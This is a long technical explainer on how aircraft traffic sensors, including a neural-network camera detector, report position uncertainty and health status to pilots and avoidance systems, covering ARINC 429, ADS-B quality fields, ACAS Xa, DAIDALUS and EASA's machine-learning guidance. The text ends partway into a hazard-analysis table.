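# Reporting uncertainty and health status from automated aircraft sensors to pilots and avoidance systems

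## What a traffic sensor reports and who uses it

Aircraft have several layers of protection against collisions. Flight plans and airspace rules keep most of them far apart, air traffic controllers separate many of the rest, and pilots steer clear of aircraft they see out of the window. Equipment that warns of an impending collision is the last layer. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the present rate for transport jets as about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Gliders, light aircraft and drones often fly with fewer of these layers. *Detect and avoid* is the function that uses a traffic sensor to find other aircraft and helps the pilot or autopilot stay clear of them.

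Pilots and avoidance systems need much more from a traffic sensor than an aircraft's position. The reported position may be accurate to ten metres or to five hundred. It may come from a new detection, or software may have projected it from one several seconds old. An empty traffic display may mean that no traffic is nearby or that the sensor has missed an aircraft, perhaps because it has failed.

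*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a sensor whose output covers all of this, a camera-based traffic detector from the Zurich company Daedalean. Daedalean analysed it jointly with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company has since sought certification for a product called PilotEye in Europe and the United States at the same time. PilotEye had passed two of four audits by 2025, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). ASDNews (2025) reported that the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean that December and that the civil work is to continue.

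### Four ways to find another aircraft

A *transponder* is a radio that replies automatically to a query from another radio. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends these queries and times the replies to calculate distance. Its antenna estimates bearing from small differences in the signal's strength and phase. The reply can also include the altitude measured by the other aircraft's altimeter. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 circular on these systems gives a nominal range of at least 14 nautical miles (26 km). TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and some gliders and ultralights carry none. If a transponder sends no altitude, TCAS can warn of the aircraft but cannot recommend a climb or descent. It stops displaying such traffic when its own aircraft is above 15,500 feet.

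With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft determines its position by satellite navigation and transmits it unprompted. A receiver (ADS-B In) picks up only aircraft that transmit, and any error in the sender's navigation carries over into the position it receives. Collision avoidance systems therefore check a broadcast against a transponder reply before using it to recommend a manoeuvre. The US Congress is moving to require receivers. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported a House and Senate agreement in November, after the 2025 collision near Washington. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final version of the bill in December, also backed by both armed services committees.

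Airborne radar detects other aircraft by timing the echoes of its own pulses, so the other aircraft don't have to transmit anything. In *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, Chen, Gill and colleagues modelled a radar with a range of 8 nautical miles and a field of view extending 15 degrees up and down and 110 degrees to either side. Because sensors of this kind measure height poorly, the team let its simulated drones turn but not climb or descend. Many drones are too small or too cheap to carry such a powerful radar.

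A camera can also detect a glider that transmits nothing, given enough light and contrast, though haze, rain and dirt on the lens reduce its range. It measures direction well, but distance is harder because software has to infer it, for example from how large the object looks.

### From a detection to an alert

Suppose a glider without a transponder is approaching an aircraft fitted with the Daedalean detector, whose processing steps Cima and colleagues describe. The camera takes a 12-megapixel picture, and ordinary software cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network draws a box around anything in a tile that it classifies as an aircraft, and gives the box a category and a confidence between 0 and 1. This confidence need not match how often such boxes are right. Each box is a *detection*, a single sighting in one image.

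A separate program, the tracker, joins detections into a *track*, a series that should belong to one aircraft. It subtracts the camera's own motion so that a stationary object does not seem to move. The glider's first detection opens a tentative track, which the system sends to the rest of the aircraft only after later detections confirm it. If the network misses the glider in some frames, the tracker extrapolates its position using an assumption about how it moves. If detections stop, the tracker deletes the track. The tentative stage filters out one-frame false alarms, but it also delays the report of a real aircraft that is already in view.

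The detect-and-avoid computer then merges the track with those from other sensors and decides whether to raise an alert. That decision depends more on time than on distance. If the glider is 2,022 metres away horizontally and the gap is closing at 65 metres a second, dividing the distance by the closing speed gives 31 seconds. TCAS uses the same division for the traffic it can detect. It issues a *traffic advisory*, which prompts the crew to look, 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, depending on altitude. It issues a *resolution advisory*, which recommends a climb or descent, at 15 to 35 seconds, again depending on altitude.

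Alerts of the detect-and-avoid kind protect a separation that aviation rules call *well clear*. For a pilot on board this was always a subjective judgement by eye, as Rorie, Monk and colleagues explain, and a computer needs a threshold instead. Under the first US standard for drones, two aircraft have lost well clear when three quantities are all below their limits: the predicted horizontal miss distance (4,000 feet), the current height difference (450 feet) and a modified time to closest approach (35 seconds). Chen and colleagues give the modified time as

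$$\tau_{mod} = -\frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,\dot r} \quad (r > D), \qquad \tau_{mod} = 0 \quad (r \le D)$$

where *r* is the horizontal distance, *ṙ* its rate of change (negative while the aircraft converge) and *D* a fixed distance equal to the miss-distance limit. Plain division goes wrong when two aircraft fly close together and converge slowly, because a short distance over a tiny closing speed still comes out as a long time. The modified version drops to zero as soon as they are within *D* of each other.

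That standard is deliberately large, so that drones turn away before they set off TCAS in an airliner. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, so Chen and colleagues tested smaller volumes for that case and favoured 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with no time element. The choice matters for the glider, which is 60 metres (197 feet) higher and on course to pass 300 metres (984 feet) to one side, inside both sets of distance limits. With *D* at 4,000 feet, its modified time is about 20 seconds, so the aircraft have already lost well clear under the larger definition but have another 21 seconds before they lose it under the smaller one. Chen and colleagues allow a drone's remote pilot 19 seconds to notice an alert, agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control and enter it.

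Other classes of aircraft have different limits. In 2017, AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reported limits of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically for small drones. A *near mid-air collision* is much closer than any of these limits, at less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### The record, field by field

The Daedalean detector sends a message at a fixed rate, for example once a second. Each message contains a time, a list of current tracks, and a status for the whole system. The fields below are the ones Cima and colleagues list, but the values are all invented for the glider above.

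| Field | Invented value | What the user loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp | 14:32:07.0 | Any way to spot old data. A two-second delay misplaces the glider by 130 m. |
| Track identifier | 417 | The link to the previous second's report. Two aircraft that cross could swap histories. |
| Category | Fixed-wing | A basis for guessing its next move. A helicopter can stop; a glider cannot. |
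| Time to collision | 31 s ± 3 s | A direct measure of urgency. The user must derive it from successive positions. |
| Relative position | 2,000 m ahead, 300 m right, 60 m above | Where to look and which way to turn. |
| Size | 15 m | A check on distance: a small drone nearby can look like a large aircraft far off. |
| Output type | Measured | The difference between a sighting and a projection, which matters most if the glider has just turned. |
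| Uncertainties | ± 300 m ahead, ± 45 m sideways, ± 9 m in height, ± 2 m in size | Any margin fitted to this track. The user must trust the figures exactly or pad them all alike. |
| Image crop | Small picture of the glider | A quick visual check. The crew can still avoid the glider without it. |
| System health | Working | The means to tell a quiet sky from a dead sensor. |

The ± figures are 95% intervals, so over many such reports, about 95 in 100 should contain the true value. The errors are also linked. If the software has overestimated the distance by 15%, it has overestimated the sideways offset, the height difference and the wingspan by 15% too. A *covariance*, a table of numbers giving the size of the errors and how they vary together, preserves that link for position and velocity, which separate ± figures lose. A camera can estimate the time to collision fairly well even when the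 glider's position is uncertain, because a steady 15% error inflates distance and closing speed equally and cancels when one is divided by the other.

### Accuracy, integrity and health

*Accuracy* is how close a reported value usually is to the truth. *Integrity* is how far a user can trust that a report's error will not exceed a stated limit without warning. *Health status* is the sensor's report of whether it is working, degraded, deliberately inhibited or failed. A healthy sensor may still lack accuracy or integrity.

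Altitude is the clearest example of a figure that is precise but wrong. Modern transponders send altitude in 25-foot steps, according to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a draft of the 2024 circular. If the altimeter behind the transponder is off by 600 feet, every aircraft nearby receives an altitude that is off by 600 feet. The final circular warns that TCAS may then issue wrong advisories, or none when the crew needs one. The FAA's introductory booklet on TCAS lists this dependence on the other aircraft's altitude among the system's limits. The receiving equipment can still pass all its own health tests, because the fault is in the other aircraft.

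TCAS bearings are crude even when everything works. Katz and colleagues note that the errors persist from one moment to the next, so averaging a few readings does little to reduce them. When TCAS has no bearing at all, it avoids misleading the crew by leaving the traffic symbol off the display and printing only a line of text with the traffic's distance, relative altitude and whether it is climbing or descending.

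Neural networks can produce both patterns. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which changing a single pixel might remove, from errors in conditions that were rare in the training data or are intrinsically hard. A tracker smooths out isolated errors, but errors from unfamiliar conditions tend to repeat from frame to frame, so they closely resemble accurate, consistent measurements. I expect these repeated errors to be more dangerous for integrity, because trackers use agreement between frames to confirm a track.

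Health status describes the condition of the detector and its surroundings, not individual measurements. The detector receives the aircraft's height above the ground as an input and suppresses its output below a set height, where traffic on the ground could trigger false alerts. The status message must then show that the suppression is deliberate. In poor light, the status should instead be "degraded", even though no component has failed.

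### Why an empty list does not mean an empty sky

When a sensor reports that it is working and shows no tracks, this means only that its tracker has no confirmed track. The detector's specified field of view is 66 degrees high and 220 degrees wide. Centred on the horizon, this covers about a third of all directions and excludes an aircraft overtaking from behind. Within the field, detection depends on the aircraft's distance and the background. Cima and colleagues show a 12-megapixel image in which a helicopter occupies one pixel. The tracker may also not yet have confirmed the track of a newly arrived aircraft. Transponder-based displays can omit aircraft too, and in dense traffic TCAS may leave out even nearby aircraft that are replying normally.

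Health status can distinguish a clear view from a failed or inhibited sensor, but it cannot flag the one-pixel helicopter, because the camera and software are both working as designed. A zoomed-in picture of an aircraft immediately confirms a detection, but Cima and colleagues point out that no comparable picture can justify the absence of a detection. They suggest measuring brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image, which could show where the system would probably miss an aircraft. The output list has no separate field for these measurements, so a single status for the whole system could hide that low sun has made one side of the view unusable.

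### A pilot who receives advice and a computer that acts alone

Cima and colleagues set out two operational concepts for the detector. In the first, a cockpit display shows the tracks and the pilot decides what to do. In the second, the tracks go to a flight computer that flies the aircraft without pilot involvement. The concepts are otherwise the same, covering small aeroplanes, helicopters or electric vertical take-off aircraft flying by day, in good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground.

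The pilot can also look out of the window, so even a track with a large uncertainty can help the pilot decide which part of the sky to search. The image crop helps the pilot recognise what to look for. The display must use different symbols for camera traffic and TCAS traffic so that the pilot can tell them apart. This requirement is sensible because a TCAS altitude comes from the other aircraft's altimeter, while a camera's altitude comes from an inferred distance.

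A flight computer can use the uncertainty in a measurement only if the sensor reports it and the software is designed to use it. According to Katz and colleagues, the avoidance system TCAS works from a single best estimate of where the other aircraft is, while its successor, ACAS X, works from a weighted set of possible positions and velocities and performs better as a result.

Health status also matters more when there is no pilot. Cima and colleagues require the host aircraft to respond to a reported malfunction or poor light by restoring the safety margin, which might mean slowing down, changing route or landing, depending on the aircraft. If the detector fails while its status still reads "working", nothing prompts the computer to do any of these. In their hazard analysis, they therefore rate an unannounced failure as more severe when a computer uses the detector than when a pilot does.

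## What standards require sensors to report and receivers to do

Most airliners have long used a common format, ARINC 429, to report sensor failures. It specifies the wiring and messages that connect their sensors, instruments and computers. Aeronautical Radio, Inc. owns the specification and controls its distribution, according to AIM's *ARINC 429 Tutorial Manual* (2019), but suppliers' tutorials and maintenance manuals describe the format openly.

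### Two status bits in every word

Each ARINC 429 message is a single word of 32 bits. Eight bits identify the quantity, such as airspeed or height, and nineteen usually carry its value. Two more can identify the sender or the intended receiver, and one helps to detect transmission errors. The remaining two, bits 30 and 31, form the *sign/status matrix*. It can show a value's sign or direction, as UEI's *ARINC 429 Tutorial* explains, and it lets the receiver test whether the data is valid. In words that carry an ordinary binary number, the four codes have these meanings:

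| Bits 31 and 30 | Meaning | When the sender uses it | Usual response of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Normal operation | The sender has found nothing wrong with the value. | Use the value. |
| 10 | Functional test | The value comes from a test. | Show it as a test and keep it out of alerts and flight control. |
| 01 | No computed data | The equipment is healthy but cannot produce a reliable value. | Blank the value and use another source until it returns. |
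| 00 | Failure warning | The sender has detected a failure that makes the value unreliable. | Discard the value, show a failure flag and change source. |

A reading marked "no computed data" or "failure warning" can't be used, but the two call for different responses from the crew. A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, typically up to about 2,500 feet. At 35,000 feet it is out of range and sends "no computed data". The crew don't need to do anything, because the reading will return during the descent. After a failure warning, the reading may never return, so the crew have to plan the landing without it.

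Only some of the Daedalean detector's health states fit this scheme. A failed detector corresponds to "failure warning", and one deliberately inhibited near the ground corresponds to "no computed data". "Degraded" has no equivalent, because the bits can only mark a value as usable or unusable. But the bits accompany every word, which is an advantage over a single status for the whole system, because a camera could send the glider's direction as normal and its distance as "no computed data".

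Receivers also need a timer to detect missing words. Some ARINC 429 words carry numbers as decimal digits and use the same two bits for plus and minus, which leaves no code for a failure. When the sender detects a failure, it should stop transmitting the affected word, so the receiver has to treat the word's absence as a warning. The receiver must also interpret those bits according to the word's format, because 00 means "failure warning" in a binary word and "plus" in a decimal one.

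Equipment makers differ in how much they use the codes. The *Component Maintenance Manual* for one cockpit voice recorder marks both "no computed data" and "failure warning" as "Not Used" in the recorder's status word. If audio recording fails, the recorder sets a different bit in the same word and also signals the fault on a separate wire. This is defensible, since the word is valid and correctly reports a fault, but a receiver that checked only bits 30 and 31 would not detect the failure.

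UEI, which sells test equipment, recommends sending wrong status codes, parity errors and out-of-range values to see how a receiver responds. These tests cover only faults that the sender has detected or that are visible in the message. A wrong but plausible value marked "normal operation" passes all these checks, and such values have led to accidents.

### Five quality fields in an ADS-B broadcast

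Status bits indicate whether a receiver should use a value, but not how accurate it is. ADS-B transmitters also broadcast the quality of their data in five coded fields. US federal regulations (Title 14, section 91.227) set a minimum for each field, which applies wherever the rules require an aircraft to broadcast.

| Field | What it describes | US minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) | The radius that should contain 95% of horizontal position errors | Under 0.05 nautical miles (93 m), category 8 |
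| Navigation Accuracy Category for Velocity (NACv) | The equivalent 95% limit for horizontal velocity | Under 10 m/s, category 1 |
| Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) | A larger *containment radius*, which errors should almost never exceed without warning | Under 0.2 nautical miles (370 m), category 7 |
| Source Integrity Level (SIL) | The probability that the error exceeds the containment radius without warning, assuming the avionics have no fault | Level 3: at most 1 in 10 million, per hour or per sample |
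| System Design Assurance (SDA) | The probability that an equipment fault causes the aircraft to transmit false or misleading data | Level 2: at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

The first two fields describe accuracy and the other three describe integrity. An aircraft that just meets the minimum may be more than 93 metres from its reported position 5% of the time, even with no fault. That is good enough for a traffic display, but a system that separates aircraft automatically has to allow for the rare large error, so it needs the 370-metre figure and its associated probability.

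The first version of ADS-B combined all this in one number, the Navigation Uncertainty Category. A transmitter derived it from the containment radius if its navigation equipment supplied one, and otherwise from the estimated accuracy, but the receiver could not tell which had been used. If a satellite navigation receiver usually gives positions good to 20 metres but can guarantee them only to 1,000 metres, a single number cannot convey both. The second version of the standard therefore reported accuracy, containment radius and the probability of exceeding that radius separately. The third moved equipment faults out of that probability into a separate field, because a sound satellite signal can still pass through badly designed avionics.

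With separate fields, each user can set its own threshold. An automatic avoidance function might reject any broadcast with a containment radius above 370 metres, including the one from the aircraft in this example, even though that aircraft's reported position is usually accurate to within 20 metres. A cockpit display could reasonably accept the same broadcast, since it only has to show the pilot where to look.

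Section 91.227 also limits delay. An aircraft must transmit its position within 2 seconds of measuring it, and must extrapolate the position to correct for all but 0.6 seconds of the delay. So even a position received directly from another aircraft is often partly a projection. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 150 metres in the uncorrected 0.6 seconds, more than the 93-metre accuracy limit.

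Reports of declining quality may reach receivers even later. The aircraft has 10 seconds to broadcast a change in most of these fields and 12 seconds for a change in containment radius. If the glider from the previous section carried ADS-B, the two aircraft would close another 780 metres in 12 seconds. That delay would take up more than a third of the 31 seconds before they meet. None of the five fields checks the altimeter's altitude, so the 600-foot altimeter error in the earlier example would leave them all unchanged.

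### What a collision avoidance system does with the data

ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, has unusually detailed public rules for receivers. The standard, RTCA DO-385, is for sale, but *SESAR 2020 TS IRS for ACAS Xa* (Jošth Adamová, Kubalčík and Boyero Pérez, 2019) summarises its surveillance requirements for a European research programme. The SESAR specification separates a tracking module, which combines measurements, from a threat module, which chooses the advisory.

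Every measurement must reach the tracking module with the time to which it applies. Transponder replies and ADS-B broadcasts arrive at irregular moments, but the threat module needs a complete report once a second, so the tracker has to extrapolate, or *coast*, each track to a common reference time. If the last measurement is 0.4 seconds old and the aircraft are closing at 65 metres a second, the tracker moves the target 26 metres. Because measured and extrapolated tracks differ only in degree, a useful report would give the age of the last measurement as well as the label "measured" or "extrapolated".

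The tracker must store an average and a covariance for position and velocity. The threat module uses these to calculate the probability that the aircraft will come too close in 0 seconds, 1 second, and so on up to 41. It combines these probabilities with penalties from a precalculated table, then recommends the manoeuvre with the best result.

A tracker has to check whether a measurement is an outlier before using it to update a track. The test uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which for a single quantity is the gap between the measured and predicted values divided by the standard deviation expected for that gap. Suppose the tracker predicts a target at 2,000 metres and the next measurement is 2,300. If the expected standard deviation is 150 metres, the gap is 2 standard deviations, which is ordinary. If the expected standard deviation is 30 metres, the gap is 10 standard deviations and the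 tracker should treat the measurement as a likely outlier. A sensor that understates its uncertainty can therefore cause a receiver to reject good data.

ACAS Xa also caps the position accuracy it accepts from a sender. Jošth Adamová and colleagues report that a revision of the design treats every position category above 7 as category 7, to prevent "over-self-confidence" in the ADS-B tracker. If an aircraft reports that 95% of its positions are within 10 metres, ACAS Xa uses 185 metres instead. This loses some real precision but protects against senders that overstate theirs. The trade-off seems reasonable because ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, and so depends less on a precise horizontal position.

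ACAS Xa issues its basic resolution advisories only when it has replies from the other aircraft's transponder, no matter how good the values in the five quality fields are. The camera-based detector has no equivalent check on a glider without a transponder, so errors in its reported uncertainty would reach the avoidance logic unchecked unless another sensor detected the same aircraft.

### Standards for detect and avoid

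RTCA, a US standards organisation, has written separate documents on detect-and-avoid systems for larger drones. DO-365 covers the whole system, DO-366 covers airborne radar, and DO-387 covers cameras, with requirements informed by simulated encounters. Readers must buy the documents from RTCA to see the exact limits on track error, coasting time and the announcement of failures, but NASA publishes the source code of DAIDALUS, the reference implementation of the alerting and guidance in DO-365.

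DAIDALUS predicts whether two aircraft will lose well clear if both keep their present velocities. It then gives the pilot an alert level and *bands*, ranges of heading, speed, climb rate and altitude that would lead to a loss of well clear. Its first version treated the reported position and velocity as exact. The second version, described by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, also accepts the variances and covariances of each aircraft's position and velocity, including the pilot's own.

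The new version draws an ellipse of possible positions around each estimate and alerts if the possible errors could lead to a loss of well clear. Whoever configures it chooses how many standard deviations to allow for. The glider's 95% intervals of ±300 metres ahead and ±45 metres to the side correspond to standard deviations of about 153 and 23 metres. Allowing for three standard deviations gives a margin of 459 metres along the line of sight and 69 metres across it. Without separate figures for the two directions, a cautious designer would have to allow 459 metres in every direction, which would cause many unnecessary alerts.

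Velocity needs different treatment, because its errors grow with time. An error of 3 metres a second shifts the predicted position by 30 metres after 10 seconds and by 300 metres after 100. If DAIDALUS used the same number of standard deviations at every distance, far-off aircraft could cause alerts all over the sky. It therefore starts with a small velocity margin and enlarges it as the aircraft come closer. (The formula printed in the paper has its two cases the wrong way round, but the text makes the intention clear.)

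Narkawicz and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the mathematics behind these margins. Their results bound the probability of a violation, whereas the usual method of adjusting parameters until simulations look acceptable gives no such bound. The bounds still depend on assumptions about how the aircraft move and on the covariance being correct. If a sensor reports a standard deviation of 50 metres when the true one is 150, the bound is calculated from an uncertainty ellipse that is too small and may not hold.

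The second version can also apply different well-clear limits to different kinds of aircraft, such as a smaller volume around slow, light ones. The category field in the detector's message therefore affects safety. If the neural network mistakes a large aircraft for a light one, the avoidance logic may protect too little space around it.

In this design, uncertainty changes the alerts and bands but not the user interface, so the pilot may not know that a wide band comes from a poor measurement. Narkawicz and colleagues also list no inputs for sensor health, so some other part of the aircraft has to detect a sensor failure, warn the pilot and start whatever response the operator has planned.

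ASTM International, another standards body, covers smaller drones in its *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442). The 2023 edition applies to drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots in lower-risk airspace, without an air traffic controller keeping them apart from other traffic. It covers avoiding aircraft with people on board, whether or not those aircraft transmit, but not avoiding other drones, birds or terrain.

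F3442 sets safety targets for the complete system and does not prescribe which sensors to use. A designer can use a less accurate camera and compensate with a faster manoeuvre or a longer detection range, provided the whole system still meets the targets. This gives small manufacturers useful freedom, but two compliant drones may report very different information about their tracks. The system integrator is responsible for every requirement, including any it delegates to a sensor supplier.

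One clause directly relevant to health reporting requires the integrator to document the system's limits, including the environments and minimum altitudes at which "the air picture is no longer valid". The operator can use this document before a flight to learn where not to rely on the system. The aircraft still needs a live status message, because dirt on the lens or low sun can invalidate the picture during a flight.

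### EASA's objectives for neural networks

The standards described so far mostly assume that engineers can specify a sensor's behaviour and then test for it. This is harder with neural networks because their behaviour depends on training data. In March 2024 EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets objectives for anyone seeking approval of a machine-learning system. The paper is non-binding guidance, but it contains the most explicit public list of what a sensor that uses machine learning should report about itself.

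Objective EXP-04 asks for an indication of the level of confidence in the output, based on actual measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. The next three ask the system to monitor itself while it runs:

- EXP-05 covers the inputs, which should stay within the conditions for which the developer established the system's performance.
- EXP-06 covers the outputs, which should stay within specified performance limits.
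- EXP-07 covers the confidence, which should stay within a specified operating level.

For the Daedalean detector, a check under EXP-06 might catch a jump in a glider's estimated wingspan from 15 metres to 150. A check under EXP-07 might catch a run of boxes with a confidence of 0.3 when the tracker normally works with 0.8. EXP-05 is harder to satisfy, because it applies to both the range of the inputs and their distribution. Software can easily check the range, for example by testing whether brightness lies between two limits. But a picture of low sun over snow may pass every such test and still be unlike anything in the training data. To detect that, the system needs some measure of how unusual the whole image is.

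EXP-04 also does not explicitly require confidence values to be calibrated. A network that attaches a confidence of 0.9 to every box gives an indication of confidence, even if only 60% of the boxes contain an aircraft. For the number to be useful to an avoidance system, the applicant would also have to show that it is calibrated. The phrase "based on actual measurements" suggests this, but the objective sets no test and no acceptable error.

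Good monitors would not be enough for approval either. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. Monitoring during operation meets some certification objectives, while mathematical verification and limits on the system's architecture meet others.

Under EXP-08 and EXP-09, EASA also wants the monitors' outputs recorded, along with enough information to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. Recording should start no later than the system does. The operator can use the data to check the safety of its flights, and the developer can look for gradual changes in the inputs, such as a new region with different terrain. An airborne system should have crash-resistant memory that keeps its contents without power, so that accident investigators can use the data.

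This would help with the repeated errors described earlier. If the detector missed a glider in haze, a recording of only its output would show an empty list and a status of "working". An investigator who also had the inputs and monitor results could determine whether the glider was visible in the image and whether the system had any sign that the conditions were unusual.

What the pilot should see is less settled. The concept paper distinguishes explanations for engineers from explanations for users in flight, and the in-flight explanations should be understandable, relevant, timely and valid. It also allows for explanations that lower a user's trust, such as a warning that the system has malfunctioned. Lower trust is appropriate in that case, and a display designed only to make pilots confident in the detector would work against it.

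EASA sorts applications by how much the system does. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. Level 1 is divided into 1A, which improves the information a person receives, and 1B, which supports decisions. A display of traffic detected by cameras probably belongs to Level 1A. The concept paper relies on existing cockpit design rules for that level and adds new principles for explaining outputs only from Level 1B. For large aeroplanes, the existing rules require a cockpit design that prevents crew errors as far as possible and helps crews manage those that still happen. EASA has equivalent rules for helicopters and vertical take-off aircraft. These rules would apply to a misleading traffic symbol, but they were not written for a sensor whose confidence varies from one object to the next.

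### What the 2025 proposal would require

In November 2025 EASA began turning this guidance into rules with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal would apply across aviation and does not set limits for any particular sensor.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about the proposal, EASA explains that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them during operation and keep traceable records. The proposal also addresses uncertain outputs and how systems behave on data from outside the intended conditions. Systems could not keep learning in service. A developer would have to retrain the network on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change, so that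 detectors across the fleet would not behave differently from one another.

EASA emphasises explanations for users and a design that lets operators understand the system's limits and intervene safely. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone operators, adds that under the draft clauses, people and the system should share an understanding of the situation, and the design should help them manage errors. These aims are broad. A developer could try to meet them with an uncertainty ellipse on the display, a "degraded" label or a short explanation, and these accounts of the proposal don't show which would be enough.

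The limits on scope matter more for the Daedalean detector. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, and 120magl reports that it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The first operational concept, in which a pilot looks at a display, could fall within these limits. The second, in which a flight computer manoeuvres without the pilot, resembles Level 3 and probably falls outside them, even though an unannounced failure is most dangerous there. Excluding such systems is cautious, because developers cannot use the new specifications to justify them, but it also leaves developers without an agreed list of what the sensor must report.

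The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. In Halldale's article, it warns against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority. It also argues that a system at the edge of its intended conditions may stop giving answers or invent them without telling the user. A traffic detector that failed in these ways would show an empty display or a false track. Keeping a pilot in charge doesn't protect against either failure unless the status message shows that the detector has left its intended conditions. EASA (2026) similarly wrote, in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

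### Binding rules and drafts in late 2026

The ADS-B minimums are law in the United States. RTCA's standards are voluntary, but the FAA can make compliance a condition for approving equipment by issuing *technical standard orders*, as it has for detect-and-avoid systems and airborne traffic radar. The rules for learned sensors are still at an earlier stage.

| Document | Standing |
|---|---|
| US section 91.227, ADS-B quality | Binding on aircraft that must broadcast |
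| ARINC 429 | Industry specification, which equipment makers adopt |
| RTCA DO-365, DO-366, DO-385 and DO-387 | Industry standards, binding where a regulator makes them a condition of approval |
| ASTM F3442 | Voluntary; the national aviation authority decides whether it applies |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of June 2026 |
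| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Draft; EASA had still to answer the comments in September 2026 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March 2026. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026, but EASA had not yet published it in September. Specific requirements for a traffic sensor would fit more naturally in the second proposal than in the first.

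EASA has begun to address systems that act without a pilot. Its June draft of the concept paper extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations with no person present, and EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. Developers of the flight-computer concept can use the draft to see what EASA is considering but cannot yet rely on it for approval.

Engineers will also need an accepted method for showing that they have met such objectives. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards in the United States and Europe, have worked on one together under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA's 2024 concept paper listed this work among the unfinished standards that would help to complete its own guidance. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. A proposed rule is not binding and the final rule may differ from it,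 so designers should take their reporting requirements from the final text.

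## Hazard analysis of announced and unannounced failures

Before regulators can limit how often a sensor may fail, engineers have to estimate how much harm each failure could do. They usually start with a *functional hazard assessment*, in which they list the system's functions, suppose that each one stops or goes wrong, and grade the consequences. They do this early in the design because the grades determine how reliable the components must be.

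Cima and colleagues list five functions for the camera-based detector: detecting aircraft, providing their tracks, monitoring the system, exchanging data with the rest of the aircraft, and predicting and avoiding collisions. A fault in the monitoring alone does little harm, since the tracks are still correct. But if detection then fails too, nobody finds out, so engineers have to consider functions in combination.

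### Severity classes and permitted failure rates

The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) defines the grades for small aeroplanes and gives each a maximum probability per flight hour, which depends on the class of aeroplane. Class I is typically a single-piston-engine aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes), and Class IV is typically a commuter aircraft.

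| Grade | Effect | Class I limit | Class IV limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to an occupant | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
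| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Cima and colleagues assume Class IV for small aeroplanes, so the last column applies to the detector in that case. Helicopters and electric vertical take-off aircraft have their own guidance.

The FAA derived the Class I limit for catastrophic failures from accident records. Light single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 flight hours. The FAA assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per million flight hours. The limits are therefore order-of-magnitude estimates, and they apply to the average over a whole fleet's life.

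The grade also determines how rigorously developers must build and check software and complex electronics. For a Class IV aircraft's primary systems, the required level runs from D for minor failures to A for catastrophic ones. No single failure may cause a catastrophe. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, the rule for large aeroplanes likewise requires more severe failures to be less probable, and covers monitoring, failure warnings and the crew's ability to respond.

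A warning can lower a failure's severity grade, because a crew that knows about the failure can act on it. In the FAA's examples for small aeroplanes, loss of the autopilot is minor with a warning and major without one. Loss of the stick pusher, which moves the controls forward to prevent a stall, is hazardous if the crew don't know about it, but minor if they receive a warning and the separate stall warning still works.

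### What an announcement is worth

Cima and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the traffic detector, both when a pilot uses its output and when a flight computer does. A threat here is another aircraft on a collision course. The last column compares the Class IV limits for announced and unannounced loss.

| User and situation | Announced loss | Unannounced loss | What the announcement buys | Permitted rate rises |
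|---|---|---|---|---|
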